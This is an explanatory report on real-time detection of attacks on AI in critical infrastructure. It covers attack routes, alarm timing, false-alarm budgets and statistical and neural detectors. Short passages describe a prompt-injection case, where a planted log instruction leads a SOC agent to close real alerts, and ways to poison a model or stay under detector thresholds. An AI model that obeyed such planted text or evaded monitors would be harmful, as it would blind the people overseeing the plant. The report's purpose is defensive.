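# Real-time detection of attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure

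## Where is AI used in critical infrastructure, and how can it be attacked?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems that a society cannot go without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, transport networks and large industrial plants. Their operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast supply and demand, support control, inspect equipment and handle alarms. These AI systems act on data from elsewhere, so anyone who can tamper with the data can change what the AI recommends or does. Real-time detection means noticing the tampering while the infrastructure is running, early enough for someone to act on it.

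Most AI in critical infrastructure consists of fairly small machine-learning models. They learn a relationship from past data, such as the one between weather and power demand, and apply it to new data. Large language models, which read and write text, came later and so far are used mostly for office and security work.

### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measures and controls physical processes. Engineers commonly sort OT and the office computers above it into levels numbered 0 to 5, called the Purdue model. Level 0 is the physical equipment, such as sensors, pumps, breakers and valves. Level 1 holds the controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the equipment on site. A controller can, for example, shut an inlet valve when a tank is full without waiting for a person. Level 2 is the supervisory system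 (SCADA), which collects data from the controllers, displays it to operators and lets them override a controller. Level 3 holds systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, list typical AI uses by level. Level 0 mainly supplies data. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads. At level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at level 3 they predict maintenance needs from the historian and give operators recommendations. Language models and AI agents (programs that take actions by themselves as well as answering questions) are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

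### AI systems now in service

The best-documented case in the water sector is K-water, South Korea's public water company. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, described AI that controls eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone, at 43 plants. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* explains that sensors send readings to the SCADA system, and models built on up to three years of plant data turn them into control values. According to Shin, the models produce these values every one to five minutes, including valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules.

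In water treatment, AI software can set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. The software uses the temperature, pH, electrical conductivity and turbidity (cloudiness) of the incoming water to classify it as one of ten types, such as "heavy rainfall" or "excessive algae". A regression model then calculates the dose. Previously, an operator ran a laboratory test, compared the result with a reference table and set the dose by hand, so responding to a sudden change took more than half an hour.

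It is less clear how far operators leave the dosing to the AI. K-water calls the plants autonomous, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited the pilot plant at Hwaseong, also describes AI as running the major processes there. But MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* (2026), which counts 44 plants, reports that operators have had trouble understanding the reasons for the AI's recommendations, and that this has limited trust and adoption. MakinaRocks sells a language model that explains the recommendations, so it has a motive to stress the problem. Still, if operators can ignore the recommendations, the AI has less control than it would in an autonomous plant. At American water plants, AI usually seems to be advisory. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations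 at wastewater plants* describes models that inform operators, who still run the plants themselves.

The MakinaRocks project also makes the division of labour in the agencies' table less clear, because K-water's language model will have real-time access to operational data. The model will, however, run on the company's own servers without an internet connection.

Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses an AI forecast of solar generation in its control room. *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes a tool that combines satellite images with weather data, refines its forecast every minute and looks up to 36 hours ahead. Controllers use it to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. Solar power briefly met 40% of Britain's electricity demand on 8 July 2025, so a badly wrong forecast would matter. The AI doesn't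 operate any equipment, and most of its inputs come from outside NESO's network.

A system at Entergy Louisiana, a US electricity company, comes closer to direct control. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that it uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are near failure, and reroutes power or sends out crews in advance. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. The paper treats the system as a notable exception, since grid companies are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation.

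### The two roles of AI

In all of these cases, the AI itself needs protecting. It is used for forecasting, control support, inspection and alert handling. For inspection, K-water has cameras with software to detect fires, leaks and trespassers. For alert handling, Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a tool from a US national laboratory that runs an AI model on site to help with SCADA alarms.

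AI's other role is to monitor and protect the plant and the other AI systems in it. A monitor may watch sensor readings, network traffic or the inputs and outputs of another model. Some monitors now include language models. CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's office for energy-sector cybersecurity, describes one that helps grid security staff find out when and where an attack is happening, and reports that it detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy. This figure is hard to use because it does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. CESER says that hallucinations, meaning output that a language model has made up, could cause both, and the project's next phase will work on preventing them.

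An attacker can target either role. Misleading the dosing model causes harm directly, while misleading the monitor gives the attacker time to cause harm by other means. Sometimes one program fills both roles. For example, a model that sorts security alerts is part of the plant's defence, but some of the text it reads may come from the attacker. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards agency NIST, therefore calls for defensive AI systems to be protected too. Its examples include plant monitoring hardened against adversarial input, and incident-response agents with tested limits on what they may do.

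### An example waterworks

An imaginary waterworks, loosely like K-water's but more cautious, makes the attacks easier to follow. It has three AI systems.

The dosing model reads the temperature, pH, conductivity and turbidity of the incoming water every few minutes and recommends a coagulant dose. An operator accepts the recommendation or changes it. An anomaly detector watches the same sensors, along with flows and tank levels, for anything unusual. The detector's alarms go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that receive and investigate security alerts. The SOC also receives alerts from the office network. A language-model agent there reads each alert and the related logs, closes the alerts that look routine and passes the rest to a person.

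### Four routes of attack

In a false data injection attack, the attacker replaces true sensor readings with false ones. Suppose a storm has made the river muddy, and an attacker changes the turbidity readings so that the water appears clear. The dosing model then recommends too little coagulant, even though it is working as designed. An operator who saw the same readings would probably make the same mistake.

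An attacker can exploit a weakness in the model itself by using an adversarial input, which is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. In the kind that NIST (2025) describes, the altered input stays similar to the original, often so similar that a person doesn't notice the change. Familiar examples involve images, such as stop signs that a vision model classifies as speed-limit signs. If a waterworks used cameras and a vision model to spot leaks, an attacker might alter an image so that the model reported a dry floor where a person would still see a puddle.

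The two routes can overlap, because the same readings can be both false data and an adversarial input. For example, an attacker might make changes to several readings that are each too small to concern an operator but together push the dosing model's recommendation far from the correct dose.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker who can edit the historian might lower the recorded doses for muddy days, and the dosing model would learn to underdose muddy water when the waterworks next retrained it. The harm could come weeks after the intrusion, when every live reading is accurate. The detector can also be poisoned if traces of an attack get into the records of "normal" operation, because it learns to accept them.

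Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which text planted in material the model reads steers what the model does. Under NIST's definition, the attack exploits the combination of a trusted party's instructions and untrusted material in one input. At the waterworks, an attacker could get an instruction into a log entry telling the agent to treat alerts from a certain machine as routine maintenance. If the agent follows the instruction, it closes alerts that a person should have seen.

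Data poisoning, as described here, happens before or during training. The other three attacks happen while the model is in use, so a real-time monitor might catch them as they happen. It can detect only the later effects of poisoning, unless it also guards the stored data.

None of the four covers ordinary hacking, and NIST leaves attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cyber security. An intruder who can already command the dosing pump doesn't need to fool the model that advises on it, but may still want to fool the monitor so that the pump's behaviour doesn't draw attention.

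### Attacks, faults and drift

Plants have problems that attackers don't cause, including faults and drift. A fault is an unintended breakdown, such as a clogged sensor or a worn bearing. Drift is gradual change in a process or its data that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, if new farms upstream slowly change the river water, the dosing model's old records match the river less and less closely.

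Attacks are intentional, but sensor readings don't show intent. A failing turbidity sensor can read low by the same amount as one whose signal an attacker has altered. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US security agencies and their partners, offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. This rule is weak because an attacker can alter data gradually, and the guidance's own list of causes of drift includes an abrupt change, an upstream switch of units from miles to kilometres.

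The difference matters for detection because an attacker can adapt. Unlike a clogging sensor, an attacker who has worked out the alarm limit can stay below it, or wait for a storm, when odd readings are easier to explain away.

### What an anomaly detector does

An anomaly detector computes a score for how far current data depart from normal. It raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise shows the operators nothing.

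One simple score uses the residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted for it. Suppose a model uses rainfall and upstream readings to predict a turbidity of 4.0 units at the intake, and the waterworks has set the alarm to sound when the residual exceeds 1.0 in either direction. A measurement of 4.3 gives a residual of 0.3 and no alarm, but a measurement of 1.5 gives a residual of −2.5 and triggers one. The alarm would be the same whether an attacker, a broken sensor or a poor prediction caused the residual.

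Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples it wrongly flags, where a sample is one set of readings taken at one moment. The detection rate is the share of attacked samples, or of whole attacks, that it flags, and the result can differ greatly depending on which is counted. For example, a test might have 10,000 normal samples and ten attacks of 20 samples each. If the detector flags 50 of the normal samples, its false-positive rate is 0.5%. If it also flags 60 of the 200 attacked samples, and these fall within nine of the ten attacks, its detection rate is 30% by sample and 90% by attack.

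Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A threshold low enough to flag every sample would detect 100% of attacks but be useless, because it would also flag all normal samples.

### Two test plants

Researchers can rarely attack a working waterworks to measure these rates, so much of the evidence comes from two small plants in Singapore that the research centre iTrust built for the purpose. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes a six-stage plant that treats about 19 litres of water a minute, roughly the flow of a garden hose, and has real industrial controllers, a SCADA system and a historian. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a three-stage distribution network, usually written WADI, that moves about 38 litres a minute through reservoir and consumer tanks and can take its water from SWaT.

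Researchers train and test detectors on recordings from both SWaT and WADI. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* describes an 11-day recording of SWaT, with seven days of normal operation followed by four days in which iTrust counts 41 attacks. The WADI recording covers 123 sensors and actuators (devices such as valves and pumps that act on the water) over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. iTrust later removed some of the WADI readings because the plant was unstable when they were recorded.

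## How fast must an alarm come, and how many false alarms can operators bear?

An alarm is only useful if it comes early enough to prevent the harm. A detector in an electrical substation may have a few thousandths of a second, while one at a waterworks may have most of an hour. A detector with more time can wait for more evidence, so it raises fewer false alarms.

### The time available

Electrical protection has the tightest limits. When a short circuit occurs, a device called a protection relay must open a circuit breaker before the current damages equipment. In modern substations, the relay sends this "trip" order over a computer network using the international standard IEC 61850. SEL, an American relay manufacturer, lists maximum delays of 3 milliseconds (ms) for trip orders, 4 ms for raw measurements of current and voltage, 10 to 100 ms for other protection messages, and 500 ms for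 slow control messages.

These limits apply to message delivery, so their effect on a detector depends on where it sits. If it checks every message before letting it through, its computing time counts towards the 3 ms. If it watches a copy of the traffic, it adds no delay, but a forged trip order may have opened the breaker before the alarm sounds.

*An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) measured how long a defender would have to detect and stop attacks in a laboratory substation. The window was about 13 ms for false measurements and 6 ms for trip orders that an attacker had forged or had recorded and resent. According to the paper, current methods would probably have difficulty acting in so little time. No person can react in 13 ms, so only an automatic response would help.

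Ordinary control is slower. A controller runs its program in a fixed, repeating cycle, and *AMORT-V1* (2026), a study of security checks on controllers, uses a deadline of 10 ms per cycle. SCADA systems poll their controllers for new readings less often. *BALLAST* (2026), which tests a defence for industrial networks, uses 500 ms as its standard polling period and 100 ms as the fast end of the range. To balance supply and demand on a power grid, control software typically sends generators new targets every few seconds.

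Tanks and reactors hold so much material that conditions inside them usually change over minutes or hours. Suppose a tank at the imaginary waterworks has 300 cubic metres of free space, and an attacker opens the inlet until inflow exceeds outflow by 400 cubic metres an hour. The tank overflows after 45 minutes. A wrong coagulant dose also takes time to do harm, because the water still has to pass through the settling tanks.

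CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet OT timing requirements, especially if they actively take part in control. A model that only advises an operator has more time to respond.

### Where the time goes

Time to detection is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm it causes. It consists of the wait for a reading, the time to compute a score, and the time to gather enough evidence for an alarm. A person usually then has to confirm that the alarm is real.

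If the waterworks takes a reading every 30 seconds, an attack begins on average 15 seconds before the next reading. The wait is longer for detectors that score a whole window of readings at once. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors at Argonne National Laboratory. One of the neural networks produced about one score for every 20 produced by a detector that scored each reading. With a reading every 30 seconds, that is one score every ten minutes.

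Computation is usually quick, even on modest hardware. The simplest tests measure how many standard deviations a reading lies from its average. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) timed one such test at 0.02 to 0.04 ms on a microcontroller, though it was monitoring a single appliance rather than a plant. In *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (2025), rule-based checks of substation messages took 0.25 ms on average and 0.40 ms at most, on a basic computer standing in for a relay. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) put a learned detector inside a controller. The detector added about 2 ms of network delay and had no measurable effect on the control cycle.

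Hardware matters more for larger models. *BALLAST* relies on a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside the plant. One calculation took 8.67 ms on a workstation processor and 105.2 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. On a Jetson, a small computer made for AI, it took 165.4 ms on the main processor and 6.06 ms on the graphics chip. The defence may use at most a tenth of the polling period, so a 500 ms period allows it 50 ms. On the workstation, the whole process, from running the model to carrying out the decision, averaged 21.9 ms. That is within the 50 ms limit but more than double the 10 ms allowed at the fastest polling rate.

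Substations allow even less time. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a detector that takes 2.44 ms per message on a GPU, just inside the 3 ms limit. The detector meets the limit only when it handles messages one at a time, because the first message in a batch has to wait for the others. This uses the GPU less efficiently than batching.

At the waterworks, even a 165 ms delay matters little because readings are 30 seconds apart. Accumulating evidence and confirming the alarm take far longer. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites an estimate of about 49 seconds for an operator to respond to one alarm, based on video of operators in simulator training. Those operators were dealing with process upsets. Confirming that someone has tampered with a turbidity signal could take much longer, because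 staff may have to draw a water sample and test it by hand.

### From error rates to false alarms

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on how often the detector makes a decision. Blakely considers one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At that frequency, a rate of 0.1% causes about three false alarms a day, and 1% causes about 29. If the detector instead made a decision at every 500 ms SCADA poll, a rate of 0.1% would cause about 173 false alarms a day.

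The same false-alarm rate produces fewer alarms when a detector makes fewer decisions. The neural network that produces one score every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day, so at 0.1% it raises a false alarm about once a week. It also has fewer chances to detect an attack, so raising fewer false alarms doesn't make it a better detector. Plants often run several detectors, and ten that each raise three false alarms a day would produce 30 a day, or fewer if some went off together.

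It is therefore more useful to start with a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms a site is prepared to handle in a given time. The site converts this budget into a false-positive rate, then measures how many attacks the detector finds at that rate. Blakely used 0.1% as the main setting but left each site to decide what its control room will tolerate.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks on any one plant are rare. If the waterworks is attacked once a year, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate raises roughly 1,050 false alarms for each real attack, even if it never misses one.

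Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general argument for office computers. The base rate is how common attacks are among everything the detector examines, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm without taking it into account. If $p$ is the base rate, $D$ the detection rate by sample and $F$ the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

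$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. If the detector finds only 70% of the attacked records, the share falls to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Because nearly all records are normal, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate.

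The waterworks makes about a million decisions a year. If it is attacked once a year, half its alarms will be real only if it has just one false alarm a year, a false-positive rate of about one in a million. These figures depend on a guess about how often attacks happen, which few operators know for their own plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC still advise operators to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

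Operators may be able to tolerate a low share of real alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, three a day take half an hour, which may be worth spending to catch an attack on the water supply. But Axelsson believed that a security officer who kept finding nothing would stop trusting the alarms and learn to ignore them all, even if there was time to investigate every one.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

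One way to reduce false alarms is to judge readings together instead of one at a time. Suppose an attacker makes turbidity read low by one standard deviation, about as much as the residual ordinarily varies. No single reading looks strange, but a run of 20 that are mostly low does. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects such a run by keeping a running score.

For each new reading, the detector does the following:

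1. It divides the residual by its usual standard deviation to get $z$, counting the suspected direction as positive. A turbidity reading that is low by 1.4 standard deviations gives $z = 1.4$.
2. It calculates how strongly the reading favours an attack over normal operation. For a bell-shaped scatter and a suspected shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, this evidence is $\delta z - \delta^2/2$. For a shift of one standard deviation it is simply $z - 0.5$.
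3. It adds the evidence to the previous score, and resets the score to zero if the result is negative.
4. It raises an alarm if the score has reached a threshold.

In one line, the score $S$ after reading number $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \delta z_t - \delta^2/2)$$

If six readings have $z$ values of 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.7, the score stays at zero for the first two, then rises to 0.9, 1.3, 2.4 and 2.6. In normal operation $z$ averages zero, so each reading lowers the score by 0.5 on average and it keeps returning to zero. During the attack $z$ averages one, so each reading raises the score by 0.5 on average.

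The threshold sets the trade between delay and false alarms. Chance alone sometimes pushes the score up, but high scores become exponentially rarer, so the threshold needs to be only about the natural logarithm of the desired number of samples between false alarms. To a first approximation, the delay is that threshold divided by the average gain per sample:

$$\text{delay in samples} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{mean samples between false alarms})}{\text{information gained per sample}}$$

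One false alarm a day means 2,880 samples between false alarms. The logarithm of that is about 8, and dividing by 0.5 gives a delay of 16 samples, or 8 minutes. One false alarm in a 30-day month means 86,400 samples, a logarithm of 11.4 and a delay of 23 samples, or about 11 minutes. Cutting false alarms thirtyfold therefore adds only about three minutes to the delay.

The size of the shift matters more. The information gained per sample is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift cuts that information to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. At one false alarm a month, the delay rises to 91 samples, or about 45 minutes. The tank in the earlier example would be overflowing by then.

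A test that judged each reading separately would be much slower at the same false-alarm rate:

| Shift in the readings | False alarms | Average delay, single readings | Approximate delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | one a day | 1 hour | 8 minutes |
| 1 standard deviation | one a month | 13.5 hours | 11 minutes |
| 0.5 standard deviations | one a day | 4.4 hours | 32 minutes |
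| 0.5 standard deviations | one a month | 3.7 days | 45 minutes |

The advantage disappears for large shifts. If the attacker moved the signal by ten standard deviations, either test would normally raise the alarm at the first reading.

The calculation assumes that samples are independent, meaning that the error in one reading doesn't help predict the error in the next. Plant data often break this assumption. If a passing cloud of silt makes the model's predictions wrong for ten minutes, 20 readings in a row can be off in the same direction without any attack, and CUSUM counts them as 20 independent pieces of evidence. False alarms then come more often than the formula predicts. For the same reason, taking readings every second instead of every 30 seconds wouldn't make detection 30 times faster. A site needs to set the threshold from its own records of normal operation.

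The other assumption is that the detector knows the size of the shift in advance. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) avoids this assumption by estimating the shift from the data. Its detector runs two copies of a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state of the grid and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. One copy assumes no attack, and the other uses running estimates of which meters an attacker has changed and by how much. A CUSUM-type test compares the two and adds up the evidence of an attack. The design suits attacks whose target and method are unknown beforehand, but the paper tests it only in simulation.

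### How many alarms can a control room handle?

Industrial plants had too many alarms long before they had AI. The best-known guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition and known to engineers as EEMUA 191. According to Reising and Montgomery's summary of the 1999 edition, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation is very likely acceptable, one to two is manageable, and more than ten is very likely unacceptable. An operator should get no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

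VanCamp reports in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that three later standards, EEMUA 191, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, all give 12 new alarms an hour as the most that one operator can manage over the long term. VanCamp notes that these targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the standards committees and need more research on human performance to support them.

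Reising and Montgomery checked 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met the target of less than one, and only two came close to the target for upsets. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The typical plant was probably worse, because the companies tended to submit data from their better consoles.

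These norms allow one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, for all the alarms on a console combined. The 29 false alarms a day from an anomaly detector with a 1% false-positive rate would take up only a fifth of that allowance, but many consoles have already used it up. ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator, and a signal that is false 1,050 times for each real event hardly fits that description.

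An explosion at an Australian gas plant in 1998 suggests that the number of alarms alone is a poor guide to what operators can bear. It killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is two to three every ten minutes, about the average rate per console in Reising and Montgomery's survey. The operators had probably learned that most of the alarms didn't matter, which is what Axelsson feared would happen with intrusion alarms.

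### False alarms in security teams

The imaginary waterworks sends its detector's alarms to the SOC, and there is better evidence on how security analysts cope with false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) asked students and other volunteers at an American university to sort 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. The participants did not know the proportion in advance.

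The median participant escalated 83% of the real attacks in the 50% group and 86% in the other, which was not a significant difference. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer overall, averaging 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6. Only 33% of the alarms its median participant escalated were real, compared with 80% in the 50% group.

The base rate can explain most of this last result, which the paper treats as a fall in analysts' performance. The figures for the 50% group imply that its members wrongly passed on about a fifth of the false alarms. If the other group had made mistakes at the same rate, only about 39% of the alarms they passed on would have been real, because they saw 43 false alarms and seven real ones. The two groups also judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, about 75%. The clearest harm from false alarms in this experiment was therefore lost time.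 The experiment lasted under an hour, so it couldn't show what happens after months of false alarms, and its 86% share of false alarms is still far below what a waterworks with one attack a year would face.

Real SOCs have much heavier loads. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person SOC. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. At 21.4 seconds each, even 24,000 alerts would take each of the nine people about 16 hours a day. From 2020, the centre used a router to handle some alerts automatically.

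Yang and colleagues classed 49% of these alerts as benign triggers, where the software correctly detected activity that turned out to have a legitimate cause. At least another 27% came from real attacks that had failed. Making the detector more accurate wouldn't remove either kind. A waterworks would have benign triggers too, such as a technician recalibrating a sensor, and giving the SOC the maintenance schedule would be the remedy.

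Analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) disagree about how much false alarms matter. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, who said that checking alarms was tedious and could lead to burnout and eventually make people less responsive. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly about definitions, because analysts don't always count benign triggers as false positives. Both studies relied on what analysts said about their work, and neither measured how many attacks the analysts missed.

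Fewer alerts would not solve every problem at the supercomputing centre either, because the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks during the period Yang and colleagues studied.

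## How does a monitor recognise manipulated sensor readings?

A monitor at a waterworks has only the sensor readings to work from, and some of them may be false. Detectors differ mainly in whether they compare the readings with limits set by engineers, the laws of physics or a record of normal operation.

Most detectors that learn from data are trained only on normal operation, because few plants have recordings of attacks. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues tested a classifier trained on attack samples from a miniature gas pipeline. When trained on about 48,000 attack samples, it found 99% of the attacked samples in the test, but with 5,000 it found only 44%. It seemed to memorise particular attacks. A detector trained on normal data avoids this problem, but it also flags faults and unusual operations.

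### Limits and rates of change

The simplest detector has an upper limit $U$ and a lower limit $L$ for each reading $y$. Its score is the distance beyond the nearer limit:

$$s = \max(y - U,\; L - y)$$

A limit alarm goes off when a sensor reading falls outside a set range. Engineers can set the limits by hand, or software can take the highest and lowest values in a record of normal operation and add a margin. The alarm catches crude attacks, such as a tank level forced to zero, but misses any false value inside the range. Blakely tested a limit alarm by adding simulated attacks to data from a sodium test loop. It raised no false alarms, but it typically flagged none of the attacked samples at the three milder of four severity levels, and 11% at the most severe.

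A detector can score how fast a reading changes, for example $|y_t - y_{t-1}|$. This catches sudden jumps, but a constant offset changes only the first difference, and a frozen sensor changes less than a healthy one. Blakely's change-based detector did no better than chance on constant offsets and ranked frozen sensors as less suspicious than normal ones. Detectors that compared levels caught the frozen sensors almost perfectly, so a plant has good reason to run both kinds.

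### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a relationship between readings that must hold whenever the plant is working normally. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe two kinds that they built into SWaT's controllers. Some apply only in a certain state. If the inlet valve is open, for instance, the flow meter behind it must show a flow. Others apply all the time, such as the rule that a tank's level must match what has flowed in and out:

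$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \hat{x}_k + \alpha\,(u_{\text{in}} - u_{\text{out}})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the expected level, $u_{\text{in}}$ and $u_{\text{out}}$ are the flows, and $\alpha$ converts flow into a change of level for a tank of that size. The score is the average gap between the expected level and the measured level $y$ over the last $n$ readings:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{x}_i - y_i|$$

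Invariants can catch a false reading that looks normal by itself, and operators can use the broken invariant to work out roughly where to look. Invariants cannot catch an attack that does not affect the process, such as one that blanks the operators' screens. They also miss false readings that agree with each other and tampering with equipment that no invariant covers.

Writing the rules takes engineers who know the plant, but software can also find rules by searching data from normal operation, as Lamberts and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a review of the field. If the inlet valve is never open while the tank is full in those data, the software makes a rule that the valve must not be open when the tank is full. The search can be slow. One run on the SWaT data took Wolsing and colleagues up to 11 days. The software can also turn coincidences into rules, which will cause false alarms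 when the plant does something new.

### Prediction from a model

A model of the whole plant generalises the tank rule. In the power-grid model that Kurt and colleagues use, the state $x$ is a list of voltage angles across the grid. A matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and a matrix $H$ describes what the meters should show in a given state. A Kalman filter predicts the state, which gives the residual:

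$$r_t = y_t - H A\,\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

With many meters there are many residuals, which a chi-squared test combines into one score:

$$g_t = r_t^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r_t$$

The matrix $S$ describes how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. Dividing by $S$ gives a large residual less weight when it comes from a noisy meter. If the noise is bell-shaped, $g$ follows a known distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 10.8 with one meter and 29.6 with ten.

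The method needs a good model, so it suits power grids better than processes whose physics is poorly known. It is also weak against slow attacks, for two reasons. The test checks each moment separately, which CUSUM can fix. The filter also corrects its estimate towards each new reading, so a slow falsification pulls the estimate along with it, and this is harder to fix.

### Principal component analysis

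Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the physical model with patterns from normal data. When demand for water rises, for example, pump speed, flow and pressure change together. PCA finds a few such patterns, called components, that account for most of the normal variation. Engineers in the process industries have monitored plants this way since about the early 1990s.

Let $z$ be the list of current readings, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean, and let the columns of $P$ be the components. Then $t = P^{\mathsf T} z$ gives the strength of each component at this moment, and $\lambda_i$ is the normal variance of component $i$. PCA yields two scores, Hotelling's $T^2$ and the squared prediction error $Q$:

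$$T^2 = \sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad Q = \lVert z - P\,t \rVert^2$$

If pump speed and flow are both extremely high, they still follow their usual relationship but are far from their normal values, so $T^2$ rises. If the flow reading is high while the pump is slow, the readings no longer fit that relationship, and $Q$ rises. A single falsified reading often raises $Q$ because the attacker has not changed the other readings that normally vary with it.

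PCA misses changes that preserve the patterns. It captures only linear relationships, and in its basic form it analyses each moment separately. A single false reading can also go unnoticed among many sensors. To reduce this problem, Blakely scored each of the plant's 143 channels and averaged only the 30 largest errors.

### Neural networks

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It learns to do this well for normal data. If $x$ is the list of $m$ readings and $\tilde{x}$ the rebuilt version, the score is the average squared error:

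$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_j - \tilde{x}_j)^2$$

This is much like PCA's $Q$, except that the network can also learn curved relationships. For example, doubling a pump's speed might more than double the pressure.

A recurrent forecaster predicts the next values from past ones. Its score has the same form, with the forecast in place of $\tilde{x}$. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), the forecasters used the last 50 readings and raised an alarm when the error exceeded 99.95% of the errors on normal data. Because it learns sequences, a forecaster can detect that a pump started at the wrong point in a cycle even if every reading is within its normal range. But its input includes the attacker's false readings, so gradually falsified readings may soon resemble the recent past.

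Large language models have done poorly at this task so far. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, tried one as a detector on SWaT data. Processing data from the whole plant at once needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory on their cluster node. When they gave the model one stage at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly on all but one stage.

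### Models of how sensors depend on each other

Some detectors first learn which sensors depend on which, then predict each sensor from the few related to it. If $f_j$ is the learned prediction for sensor $j$ and $\sigma_j$ its usual error, a simple score is the worst disagreement:

$$s = \max_j \frac{|x_j - f_j(\text{related sensors})|}{\sigma_j}$$

Because each prediction uses few sensors, one broken relationship stands out even in a large plant. A detector called TABOR also checks timing. For example, it learns that a tank normally fills for 30 minutes and raises an alarm if the inlet valve is still open after that.

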